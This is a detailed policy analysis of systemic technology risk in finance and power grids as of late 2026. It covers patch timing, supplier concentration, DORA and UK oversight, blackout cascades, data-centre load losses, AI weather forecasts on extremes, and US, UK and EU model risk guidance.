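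Suppose that a bank can test a software patch for five days before installing it, and that testing cuts the chance of the patch causing an outage from 1% to 0.2%. If the daily chance of an attack through the unpatched flaw is 0.1%, waiting adds 0.5 percentage points of risk and testing removes 0.8, so the bank should test. If AI raises the daily chance of an attack to 0.5%, waiting adds 2.5 points, so the bank should install the patch at once. But if it installs 50 such patches a year without testing, its chance of at least one outage caused by a patch is about 39%, compared with about 10% if it tests them all.

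This choice is sensible for one bank but worrying for the system, since banks that hurry to install the same faulty patch will have outages at the same time, as CrowdStrike's customers did. Breeden made the same comparison in June. Denis Beau of the Bank of France has suggested that regulators could eventually set deadlines for installing patches. A common deadline would leave fewer banks exposed to attack, but it would also push them all to install the same patch within a few days. Having a small group install it first would help, though the other banks would stay exposed while they waited.

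### Are a few large suppliers safer?

A large cloud company can afford better engineers and more spare equipment than a small one, and can patch its systems faster, so moving to it may reduce a bank's outages. Suppose ten banks each use a small supplier that is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they all move to one large supplier that is down 0.1% of the time, each bank's downtime falls to about 8.8 hours a year.

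| | Ten small suppliers | One large supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime for each bank in a year | 44 hours | 8.8 hours |
| Total across the ten banks | 438 hours | 88 hours |
| Time with all ten down together | Effectively none | 8.8 hours |

Every bank gains from the move. Society also gains unless an hour with all ten banks down costs more than 50 times as much as an hour with one down, or five times as much as ten separate one-hour outages. A loss that large is quite possible with payments. If one bank's cards fail, many customers can pay with another bank's card, but if all cards fail, shops lose sales. For an internal research tool, a shared outage would probably not be much worse than ten separate ones.

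The weak point of the example is its assumption that large suppliers are five times as reliable, which regulators would need comparable outage records to check. But small suppliers can be shared too. In one Bank of England scenario, large banks and major suppliers adapt to AI-assisted attacks, while problems spread to many firms through smaller shared suppliers and common software components. The European Systemic Risk Board similarly notes that part of the cost of security is fixed, which weighs more on smaller institutions.

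Breaking up the large suppliers could make the system less safe. Banks can keep most of the benefit of using them if they keep failures small, for example by running copies of their systems in separate zones. For a few essential firms, Breeden has raised the possibility of requiring completely separate backup systems.

A supplier's size protects customers less when the product is an AI model. The June order covered Anthropic's most advanced models, so customers lost access because of what the models could do, not because the supplier was small or badly run.

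### Who supervises the suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which began to apply in January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee critical technology suppliers directly. The European Supervisory Authorities (2025), the EU's three financial regulators, collected firms' contract registers and assessed each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in firms' critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical. PwC Legal's *ESAs Publish First List Of Critical ICT Third-party Providers Under DORA* lists them, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom. Supervisors can inspect these companies and ask them to fix problems. As a last resort, national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their contracts, though this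 would be hard to do when firms have no alternative supplier.

The UK passed its own law in 2023 but designated no companies under it until July 2026, when it named Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) notes that a cloud outage had affected numerous financial firms in October 2025. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can demand information from the four companies, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. These powers cover only the important services the companies sell to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for managing the risks from their own suppliers.

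Google was on both lists when its London data centre lost power in October, about three months after UK oversight began. The outage came too early to show whether the UK rules work, and no rules will prevent every power cut. CrowdStrike was on neither list, although its update caused the most expensive of these failures.

As of early December 2026, neither list includes a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the joint EU oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria in future, but gave no date. Supervisors already oversee Google and Microsoft, which also supply AI models, but mainly because of their cloud services.

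Until then, the pressure on AI companies comes mostly through their customers. In July the EU regulators set out how financial firms should manage risks from advanced AI. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026) explains that this put no new legal duties on AI suppliers, but that banks will pass the demands on to them in contracts. The ECB told the large banks it supervises to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-related cyber threats (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms with an AI company, but a small one probably has to accept the standard contract.

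Designation would let European supervisors inspect an AI company and ask how it would keep serving banks in an emergency. Designation would not have stopped the June order, which bound Anthropic under US law. A European bank could have prepared for the order only by having another model tested and ready, and nearly all the leading models also come from outside the EU.

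## Power grids and other physical networks

Cloud companies and AI developers need electricity, and the grid that delivers it can also fail in a cascade. A grid stores almost no energy, so power stations have to match consumption from moment to moment. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles a second (60 hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe, falls when they produce too little and rises when they produce too much. Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current along the lines, also has to stay within limits. Protection devices disconnect, or "trip", lines and generators when a reading goes out of range, because staying connected could damage them severely.

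### How a blackout spreads

When a line trips, its flow moves to other lines almost instantly. The current divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties, so nobody chooses the new route. The extra current heats the remaining lines and makes them expand, so a line may sag until it touches a tree and short-circuits. Protection devices then disconnect it within a few hundredths of a second.

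Suppose that five identical lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW), feed a city that uses 375 MW.

| Lines in service | Flow on each line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 MW | Normal |
| 4 | 94 MW | Close to the limit |
| 3 | 125 MW | All three overload and trip |

In general, if N identical lines each run at a share u of their capacity, they can survive the loss of any j of them only if

u ≤ 1 − j / N.

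These five lines would have to run at 60% of capacity or less to survive the loss of two. Operators normally plan for the loss of any single line or generator, and after such a loss they try to restore the margin before anything else fails.

Financial contagion often weakens as it spreads because each failing bank's equity absorbs part of the loss, but a grid cascade can get stronger because the same total flow has to fit on fewer lines. Expectations also matter less in a grid, since a line trips only when its own readings go out of range, while depositors may run because they expect others to. Engineers who know how owners have set their protection devices can therefore calculate a grid cascade far better than economists can calculate a bank run.

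Grid operators also have a remedy that finance lacks, called load shedding, in which they deliberately cut off some customers. If the operator in the example cuts demand from 375 to 300 MW after the second line fails, the other three lines survive and four fifths of the city keeps its power. But a person or device has to make the cut before those lines trip.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A joint US–Canadian task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines.

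At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working because of a programming error that took effect only when two processes tried to change the same data at the same time. The operators saw nothing on their screens to indicate that the alarms had stopped, so they took the silence to mean that all was well. The regional organisation responsible for overseeing FirstEnergy also had trouble with its monitoring software that afternoon.

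Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched trees and tripped. The first was carrying only 44% of its emergency limit, the second 88% and the third 93%, because each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Smaller lines then began to fail. At 4:06 another major line tripped without touching anything, because its protection device registered heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

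The task force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 could have prevented the wider collapse, which cut off about 61,800 MW. The operators had almost two hours to act after the alarms failed, but they didn't know they needed to.

AI did not cause this blackout. The alarm software was conventional, and its failure would have done little harm if staff had known about it. An AI monitor that stopped silently, or wrongly kept reporting normal conditions, could mislead operators in the same way. A separate signal confirming every few seconds that the monitor is running would reveal that it had stopped, but not that its reports were wrong.

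### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the findings of a 49-member expert panel in 2026. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* calls the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

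Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, while lightly loaded lines raise it. That morning, operators used an agreed procedure to damp swings in power, called oscillations, on the grid. The procedure worked, but it left the lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage.

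Generators then began to disconnect to protect themselves from the high voltage. Some had been absorbing reactive power, so their disconnection raised the voltage for the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
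| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The sequence took 24 seconds. Automatic load shedding started in both countries but could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Shedding load helps when lines carry too much power or generators produce too little. It does not fix high voltage, and can raise voltage further by leaving lines less loaded.

Several safeguards were weak at once. Many wind and solar plants adjusted their reactive power only in proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Some conventional plants did not control voltage as the rules required. Many generators' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system. Operators switched shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, by hand. At 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

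The panel found no single root cause and did not list AI among the factors. The collapse was close to what Perrow called a system accident. Faster control would have helped, but an ordinary automatic switch can connect a shunt reactor when voltage passes a set level, so the blackout gives little support for AI control.

### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs communications networks to run its control rooms, and those networks need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models how failures can cascade between networks that depend on each other in this way.

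Their model has two networks with the same number of nodes, say power stations and computer servers. Each station is paired with one server. A node works only if its partner works and it is still linked to the main cluster of its own network. When some stations fail, so do their servers. That cuts other servers off from the main cluster, so the stations paired with them fail too, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

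If nodes link at random and have k links on average, and a share p of the stations survives the initial failure, the share P that still works at the end is

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP))² for two interdependent networks, and

P = p × (1 − e^(−kP)) for one network alone.

The part in brackets is the chance that a node is linked to the main cluster. Interdependence squares it because a station and its server both have to be linked. With four links per node:

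| Stations that fail at the start | Share still working, one network | Share still working, two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |

A single network deteriorates gradually and collapses completely only when 75% of its nodes fail. In the interdependent pair, more than a third of the system still works when 38% of nodes fail, but none of it works at 39%. Seeing the pair withstand a 30% failure would have given observers little warning of this collapse.

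Buldyrev and colleagues also found that a few highly connected hubs, which make a single network more resistant to random failures, make interdependent networks more fragile. One reason is that a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network.

The model leaves out much of how grids work. Its nodes fail when they are cut off from the main cluster, whereas real lines fail from overload or abnormal voltage, and a disconnected part of a grid can keep running if it has its own generators. *Cascading failures in interdependent networks with finite functional components* (2016) lets small disconnected clusters keep working. The model also assumes that the networks depend on each other completely, which is unrealistic because many phone masts have batteries and a power station can usually run for a while without its control centre. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin found that weaker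 dependence makes the collapse gradual instead of sudden.

Korkali, Hines and colleagues (2017) made a more basic criticism by replacing the abstract failures with models of how power flows and letting the communication network help operators respond. More links between the two networks then usually made the grid safer, because the benefit of control during a cascade outweighed the added exposure.

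Harmful feedback between networks does happen, though. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, operators cut off about 20,000 MW of demand to prevent a total blackout. Some of the cuts hit gas wells and processing plants, leaving power stations with less fuel. The grid still kept running, partly because operators could choose how much demand to cut, an option the 2010 model does not include.

An AI controller could also create a mutual dependence. If the program that balances a grid runs in a distant data centre, the grid depends on a data centre that itself needs the grid's power. A local copy of the program, or a simple fallback rule at each substation, would break the loop.

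### What AI does for grid operators

Grid operators use AI mostly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, so that they can decide which power stations to start. Britain's system operator, for example, has worked with the non-profit Open Climate Fix on machine-learning forecasts of solar output. Much of the public work on using AI to control grids is still in simulation. The French transmission company RTE has run competitions in which reinforcement learning programs keep a simulated grid running by rerouting power. These competitions are good tests of the idea, but operators are not using the winning programs to run a national grid.

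Forecasts matter most on extreme days, but the records include few such days. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, appears to have had its highest demand ever on 2 July 2026, according to preliminary data reported by ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models were worse than a physics-based model at predicting record heat, cold and wind. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the reverse for record heat. Much of the difference comes from what each forecast is meant to represent.

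Suppose there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will reach 36°C and a 10% chance that it will reach 42°C, a local record. A model that minimises its average squared error predicts the mean, 36.6°C, which does not show that a record is possible. Zhang and colleagues compared AI models that produce one number with a single run of a physics-based model, which describes one possible future and so sometimes includes the record.

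How AI and physics-based weather models compare on extremes also depends on the test. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the same physics-based model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The physics-based model tended to do best when the test counted only the occasions when a record occurred. That test never penalises false alarms, so a model that predicted a record every day would score well. The AI models generally did better on tests that also counted false alarms. They missed more extremes, while the physics-based model predicted too many.

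Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles and the ECMWF's physics-based one on temperatures over land in 2022.

| | Physics-based | Physics-based, with statistical correction | WeatherNext 2 (AI) | WeatherGen (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 9–17% | 11–21% |
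| Records that occurred for each one forecast, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.94–0.96 |

The raw physics-based ensemble predicted too few heat records. A standard correction reduced missed records as much as AI did, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many. Only the AI ensembles predicted records at about the right frequency.

That helps a grid operator decide whether to pay for extra reserves. If reserves cost 1 million and would prevent a shortage costing 50 million, buying them makes sense when the chance of a shortage is above 2%. If the true chance is 2.5% but a forecast understates it by the factor of 1.48 in the table, the forecast gives 1.7% and the operator doesn't buy the reserves.

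The result covers only heat in a single year, while cold and storms also threaten grids. Biegert and colleagues note that several studies found AI models underestimate the strongest winds in cyclones. But these findings come largely from models that predict a single number. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected for that and found that AI models had more potential than physics-based models in most cases.

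Demand forecasts can be wrong even when weather forecasts are accurate. Above some temperature, nearly every air conditioner is already running and demand rises more slowly, which is a form of distribution shift. PJM (2026) reported that its load forecast was accurate ahead of the hotter days in July 2026, and that wildfire smoke then lowered both temperatures and demand. A model trained on summers with little smoke would tend to overestimate demand on such days. Overestimating demand wastes money, while underestimating it can cause a shortage.

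### When everybody uses the same forecast

Neighbouring grids share power, which works best when they aren't all short at once. If ten regions each forecast their own demand with a typical error of 500 MW, their errors add up in the same way as the lenders' errors did.

| | Typical error in one region | Typical error for all ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasts, independent errors | 500 MW | 1,580 MW |
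| Separate forecasts, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 500 MW | 3,710 MW |
| One shared forecast, 25% more accurate, same error everywhere | 375 MW | 3,750 MW |

The 25% figure matches the improvement in overall accuracy that Wessel and colleagues measured for WeatherNext 2 three days ahead. Each region gains by switching from its own forecast to the shared one, but if the errors of the separate forecasts already had a correlation of 0.5, the ten regions together need slightly more reserves than before. Shared credit models create the same externality. At that correlation, sharing would reduce total reserves if the shared forecast were more than about 26% better.

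Weather forecasts probably already share many errors. All the forecasts in the study by Wessel and colleagues started from the ECMWF's estimate of current conditions, and so did those that Biegert and colleagues compared. A mistake in that estimate would affect them all, whichever company built the model.

A shared forecast can also make many customers draw power at the same time. If 200,000 home batteries use the same price forecast and all start charging at 3 a.m., each drawing 5 kilowatts, demand jumps by 1,000 MW within moments, about as much as a large power station produces. Retailers could easily prevent this by staggering start times, as long as they know that their rivals' batteries use the same forecast.

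### Data centres that leave the grid together

Data centres protect their computers from dips in voltage by switching to batteries and then, if necessary, to diesel generators. On 10 July 2024, data centres in northern Virginia drawing an estimated 1,500 MW did this at about the same time. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes how it happened in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

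A part failed on a major power line at about 7 p.m. Lines often recover from a brief fault, so automatic equipment reconnects them to check whether the fault has cleared. This one had not, and the repeated attempts to reconnect the line caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds. The longest lasted 66 milliseconds.

Some data centres were set to move to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and to stay there until staff switched them back by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

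Reconnecting a line and protecting computers from a supply that keeps flickering are both sensible rules, and both worked as intended. Together they removed as much demand as a large city might use. The sudden drop in demand raised frequency to 60.047 Hz and voltage to 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment to bring the voltage down. NERC pointed out that planners had prepared for losing large generators, but not for losing so much demand at once.

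A similar event, also of about 1,500 MW, followed in February 2025, and a much larger one occurred on 22 July 2026. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presents PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. Badly tightened bolts had apparently let part of a line overheat until a cable pulled free. The line tripped at 07:56:09, and automatic equipment tried to reconnect it. By 07:56:33, data centres using 2,970 MW had disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, and about a minute later a second group using 1,099 MW also disconnected.

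PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%, somewhat less than the two groups combined. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Operators brought the balance back within limits in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the rules allow, and the data centres returned to the grid within half an hour.

The second wave makes this event more worrying than the one in 2024. The first group of data centres reacted to a common shock, the faulty line, but the second seems to have reacted to the first group's response, which would be contagion. The second group was smaller, so the cascade died out. Like banks in a fire sale, the data centres protected themselves and made things worse for everyone else.

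PJM serves around 10,000 MW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). If the same share disconnected at once as in July, the loss would be about 15,000 MW. This estimate assumes that new sites cluster in one area and use the old protection settings. Neither is inevitable, but the possibility shows why regulators want new rules before those sites open.

How much of this is a risk from AI is debatable. Data centres also run websites, company software and cryptocurrency mining, and no AI system decided to disconnect them from the grid. But AI is a major reason for the new construction. Training an AI model can also make thousands of chips speed up and pause together, so a data centre's power demand may swing suddenly even when the grid has no fault.

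### What regulators had done by late 2026

In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that NERC had evaluated 33,282 MW of data centres, and that grid operators' models could not predict how 77% of that capacity would behave in a disturbance. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting data centres' protection settings and installing fault recorders. Companies had to report what they had done, but faced no penalty if they had not taken the actions.

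On 16 July, six days before the largest loss, the US federal energy regulator, FERC, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order that gave NERC until 31 December to submit binding standards. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposed standards had passed NERC's final ballot by October. They covered sites of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above. NERC's spring draft would have started at 20 MW, so ten 40 MW sites that the draft would have covered could now escape the rules while together cutting 400 MW of demand.

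Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM made separate submissions to FERC in November. NERC's first standards mainly cover data and the terms on which sites connect. They don't set a minimum for "ride-through", the dips in voltage or frequency that a site must withstand without disconnecting from the grid. NERC expects to add one in 2027.

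PJM's proposal would take effect sooner. From 16 January 2027, new computing sites of 50 MW or more would have to meet ride-through requirements before connecting, and existing ones would generally have a year to comply. PJM says the rules would have reduced the impact of the July event. The Texas grid operator also has ride-through requirements for such sites and requires detailed models showing they can comply, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026).

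The data centre industry's trade group told SAN that rules should reflect the technical limits of its equipment and not single out one industry. The second point is fair, since wind and solar plants also used to disconnect during grid disturbances. PJM adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019. But protection settings in Spain differed from binding requirements in 2025, so regulators will also need to test whether sites comply.

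### Guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, the main joint guidance on AI in physical infrastructure. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers.

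Under the guidance's four principles, operators should understand the risks particular to AI, decide whether a use justifies them, set up governance with continuous testing, and build in safety measures such as human oversight and incident plans. Its two examples of what can go wrong are a model of an industrial process becoming less accurate over time and AI leading staff or systems to bypass safety procedures.

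A water company might use a model to set the chlorine dose from measurements of the incoming water. If the company starts drawing from a different river, the model's doses could drift out of the safe range while every pump still works normally. An independent sensor that stops the pump above a fixed dose would limit the harm, even if no one understood the model.

Human oversight is harder to apply to a grid. It could have worked in Ohio, where operators had almost two hours. In Spain the decisive steps took 24 seconds, so people could only have acted beforehand, by limiting what each device may do and testing how the devices behave together. The guidance is also voluntary, and an operator can't determine from the principles alone how much testing is enough.

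### From a power failure to payments and markets

If a grid failure cuts power to a large city, shops without backup power cannot take cards, and cash machines stop working. Data centres switch to generators, so banks' central systems keep running. But some phone masts have only a few hours of battery power, and once that runs out, even shops with generators may be unable to reach their customers' banks.

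The disruption then reaches the banks through missing payments. Suppose bank B has 20 million in cash, expects 100 million from bank A in the morning, and must pay bank C 100 million in the afternoon. If A cannot send the money, B can pay only 20 million, and C may have to delay its own payments. Nobody has lost money yet, and the central bank can safely lend B the missing 80 million if B has collateral and can still communicate.

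Payment failures can affect markets when a payment has a strict deadline. Traders who buy derivatives through a clearing house, which guarantees trades between its members, must hand over more collateral when prices move against them. If a solvent fund's bank cannot send the money, the fund might miss the deadline, and the clearing house could then sell the fund's positions. If this happened to many funds, it could set off a fire sale.

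In October 2026, a power cut at a London data centre stopped Revolut's card payments, which shows that the early part of this path is realistic. There is much less evidence for the later part. The 2003 blackout began shortly after US stock markets had closed, and the New York Stock Exchange opened the next morning on backup power.

Backup generators also create a conflict between the two networks. When Virginia's data centres left the grid in July 2026, they protected the services running on them, which could include payments, but disturbed the grid. Under ride-through rules, data centres accept slightly more risk to their own computers so that everybody has a steadier supply.

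### How much evidence there is

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented case of an AI system's decision causing a cascade in a power grid or another physical network. The blackouts of 2003 and 2025 had other causes. The data centre losses were modest cascades, but fixed protection rules caused them, and operators contained them without a blackout. Concern about AI controllers therefore rests on theory, simulations and accidents with older automation.

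The lack of grid failures caused by AI is only mildly reassuring, because operators have given AI so little control over grids. If no event occurs in T years of operation, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3 / T a year. Suppose 20 control rooms had each let AI reroute power for two years without causing a cascading failure. That would be 40 years of operation, so the upper limit would be about one cascade every 13 years for each control room. At that rate, a grid with several such control rooms would average one every few years.

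## Model risk management inside one institution

Banks have had much longer than utilities to work out how to check the models they depend on. Model risk is the possibility of harm from decisions based on models that are wrong or misused, and model risk management is the checks that limit it. Even an accurate model can cause losses if misused, for example if a bank uses a credit card model to approve mortgages.

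### Checking one credit model

Suppose a bank has built a machine-learning model to estimate the chance that a small business will default on a loan within a year. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the checks the bank should make. The British equivalent is *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), often called SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

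The bank first enters the model in its inventory, a list of all its models with the purpose, owner, known weaknesses and latest test results of each. The PRA also wants the entry to give the model's operating boundaries, meaning the range of data the developers used. If unemployment stayed between 4% and 7% in that data, the bank should trust the model less when unemployment reaches 10%.

Next, the bank rates the model's importance, which US regulators call materiality, by its purpose and the amount of money involved. A model that decides on 3 billion in loans should get far more testing than one that predicts how many customers will phone on a Monday.

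Validators then check whether the relationships in the model make sense. If the model treats a recent change of address as a strong warning, there may be a good reason, or the pattern may only reflect one shopping centre that failed during the years in the records. For complex models, validators often use tools that estimate how much each input contributes to the result. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for banks' risk chiefs, warns that these tools can rank inputs wrongly when the inputs are correlated, as a firm's sales and number of employees usually are. Validators can also find odd results by comparing the model with a simple regression.

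Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default probability of 2%, about 200 should default. If 260 do, and defaults are independent, the gap is more than four standard deviations and the model is almost certainly wrong. But defaults rise together in a recession, so validators would also check whether the borrowers with the worst scores defaulted most often. A model can rank borrowers well and still underestimate every borrower's risk in a bad year.

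At every stage, the model needs what US regulators call effective challenge, which is criticism from people who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective, and have enough influence to get the model changed. A junior analyst who reports to the model's developer may well find the shopping centre problem, but probably can't stop the bank from using the model.

Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. Defaults take months to appear, so the bank also has to watch for earlier signs, such as new applicants who look different from those in the records. The PRA thinks checking every six months may not be often enough for models that keep adjusting themselves, and suggests that banks approve a fallback model in advance. Monitoring would probably have shown that the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was outdated.

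### Aggregate model risk

Aggregate model risk is the risk from all of an institution's models taken together, including the risk from the data, assumptions and methods they share. For example, a bank might use the same unemployment forecast in the models that assess credit, set interest rates and decide how much to set aside for losses. If the forecast is too optimistic, the bank lends to too many weak firms, charges them too little interest and keeps too small a reserve, all in the same year. As with the grid regions that shared a forecast, the three errors add up in full instead of partly cancelling.

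Banks can only find such links if their inventories are complete. The PRA found missing or inaccurate entries, including AI models that banks had rated low in complexity, contrary to their own policies. It also warned that a bank may use the same AI technique in several countries or loan portfolios, and that each use can look minor when validators assess it separately.

### How the US guidance changed

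In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on model risk management known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve published as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

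The steps for checking a model changed little, but the new guidance has a narrower scope and less force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

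A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". As a result, the guidance may cover one model in a system but not another. It still covers the small-business credit model, because that is ordinary machine learning. But if the bank uses an LLM to read each applicant's accounts and pass a profit figure to the credit model, the guidance does not cover the LLM, even though the credit model's accuracy depends on it. The agencies say banks should rely on their general risk management for such tools.

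The guidance also leaves out software that follows fixed rules and is not based on statistical or financial theory, so Power Peg, the old code that caused Knight Capital's losses in 2012, would probably not have counted as a model.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to LLMs was slowing careful use of them, but objects that the agencies removed the old framework for these systems without replacing it. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that SR 11-7 was in effect a rule, despite being called guidance. Banks may therefore doubt that examiners will treat the new text as optional.

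In April the agencies promised to issue a public request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request does not seem to have appeared. The OCC's list of bulletins (2026) included no such request up to 13 November. Around the end of that month the FDIC published its own request, but it was about how the agency examines banks' IT, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

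### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. The OCC calls these systems "Super Intelligence", the term that federal agencies, following an executive order, now use for what they used to call AI. The term does not mean that the systems outperform people.

The main idea is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. The OCC's example is that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Its sample rating system has four tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) places AI that makes real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI that assists with underwriting in the second.

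Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors behind the rating:

- the consequences of the decision
- whether the bank can reverse it
- the effect on customers or finances
- autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- explainability
- provenance

None of them is the number of other banks that use the same system.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, and Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. The OCC also wrote that it did not mean to imply that banks must aggregate these risks. SR 26-2 describes it as sound practice to assess risk across all of a bank's models, but it excludes LLMs and agents. So neither document clearly calls for a bank to add up the risks from all of its LLMs, even if they all run on the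 same supplier's model.

### Britain and the European Union

| | Which lenders | LLMs and agents | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance of April 2026 (SR 26-2) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded | Not enforceable |
| OCC framework of November 2026 | Those the OCC supervises | Main subject | Advice to examiners |
| UK principles (SS1/23), in effect since May 2024 | Those with approval to calculate capital using their own models | Included if they count as models | Supervisory expectations |
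| EU AI Act rules on credit scoring | Those that score individuals | Included if used for scoring | Binding from December 2027 |

The British principles cover more kinds of system than the US guidance, which defines models as producing quantitative estimates. The Prudential Regulation Authority applies its principles whatever the technology and accepts qualitative output, so an LLM that writes opinions of borrowers could count as a model. It also wants banks to consider similar checks for complex rule-based software that affects important decisions, which might have included software like Power Peg. A named senior manager is responsible for the whole process, and the bank assesses itself at least once a year. Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* explains that the principles have also covered the models these banks use in stress tests since April 2026.

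The EU's AI Act treats scoring people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, and lenders will have to monitor such systems, keep logs and report incidents. The European Banking Authority found that these duties complement banks' existing obligations, according to Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*. In 2025 the authority saw no immediate need for new guidelines. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the trade association Leaseurope reported. The rules exist mainly to protect borrowers, so the high-risk credit category does not cover models that rate large companies or trade bonds.

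### Why LLMs and agents are hard to validate

The usual steps in model risk management work best on a model with a fixed list of inputs, a single number as output, and a developer who will answer questions. LLMs and agents often have none of these.

An LLM's output can vary, so one correct answer does not show that the next will be correct. To be 95% confident that an LLM misreads an applicant's accounts less than once in 1,000 times, a bank would need about 3,000 tests in a row without a mistake. Testing on that scale is affordable, since the LLM does the reading, but somebody has to know the right answer in every case.

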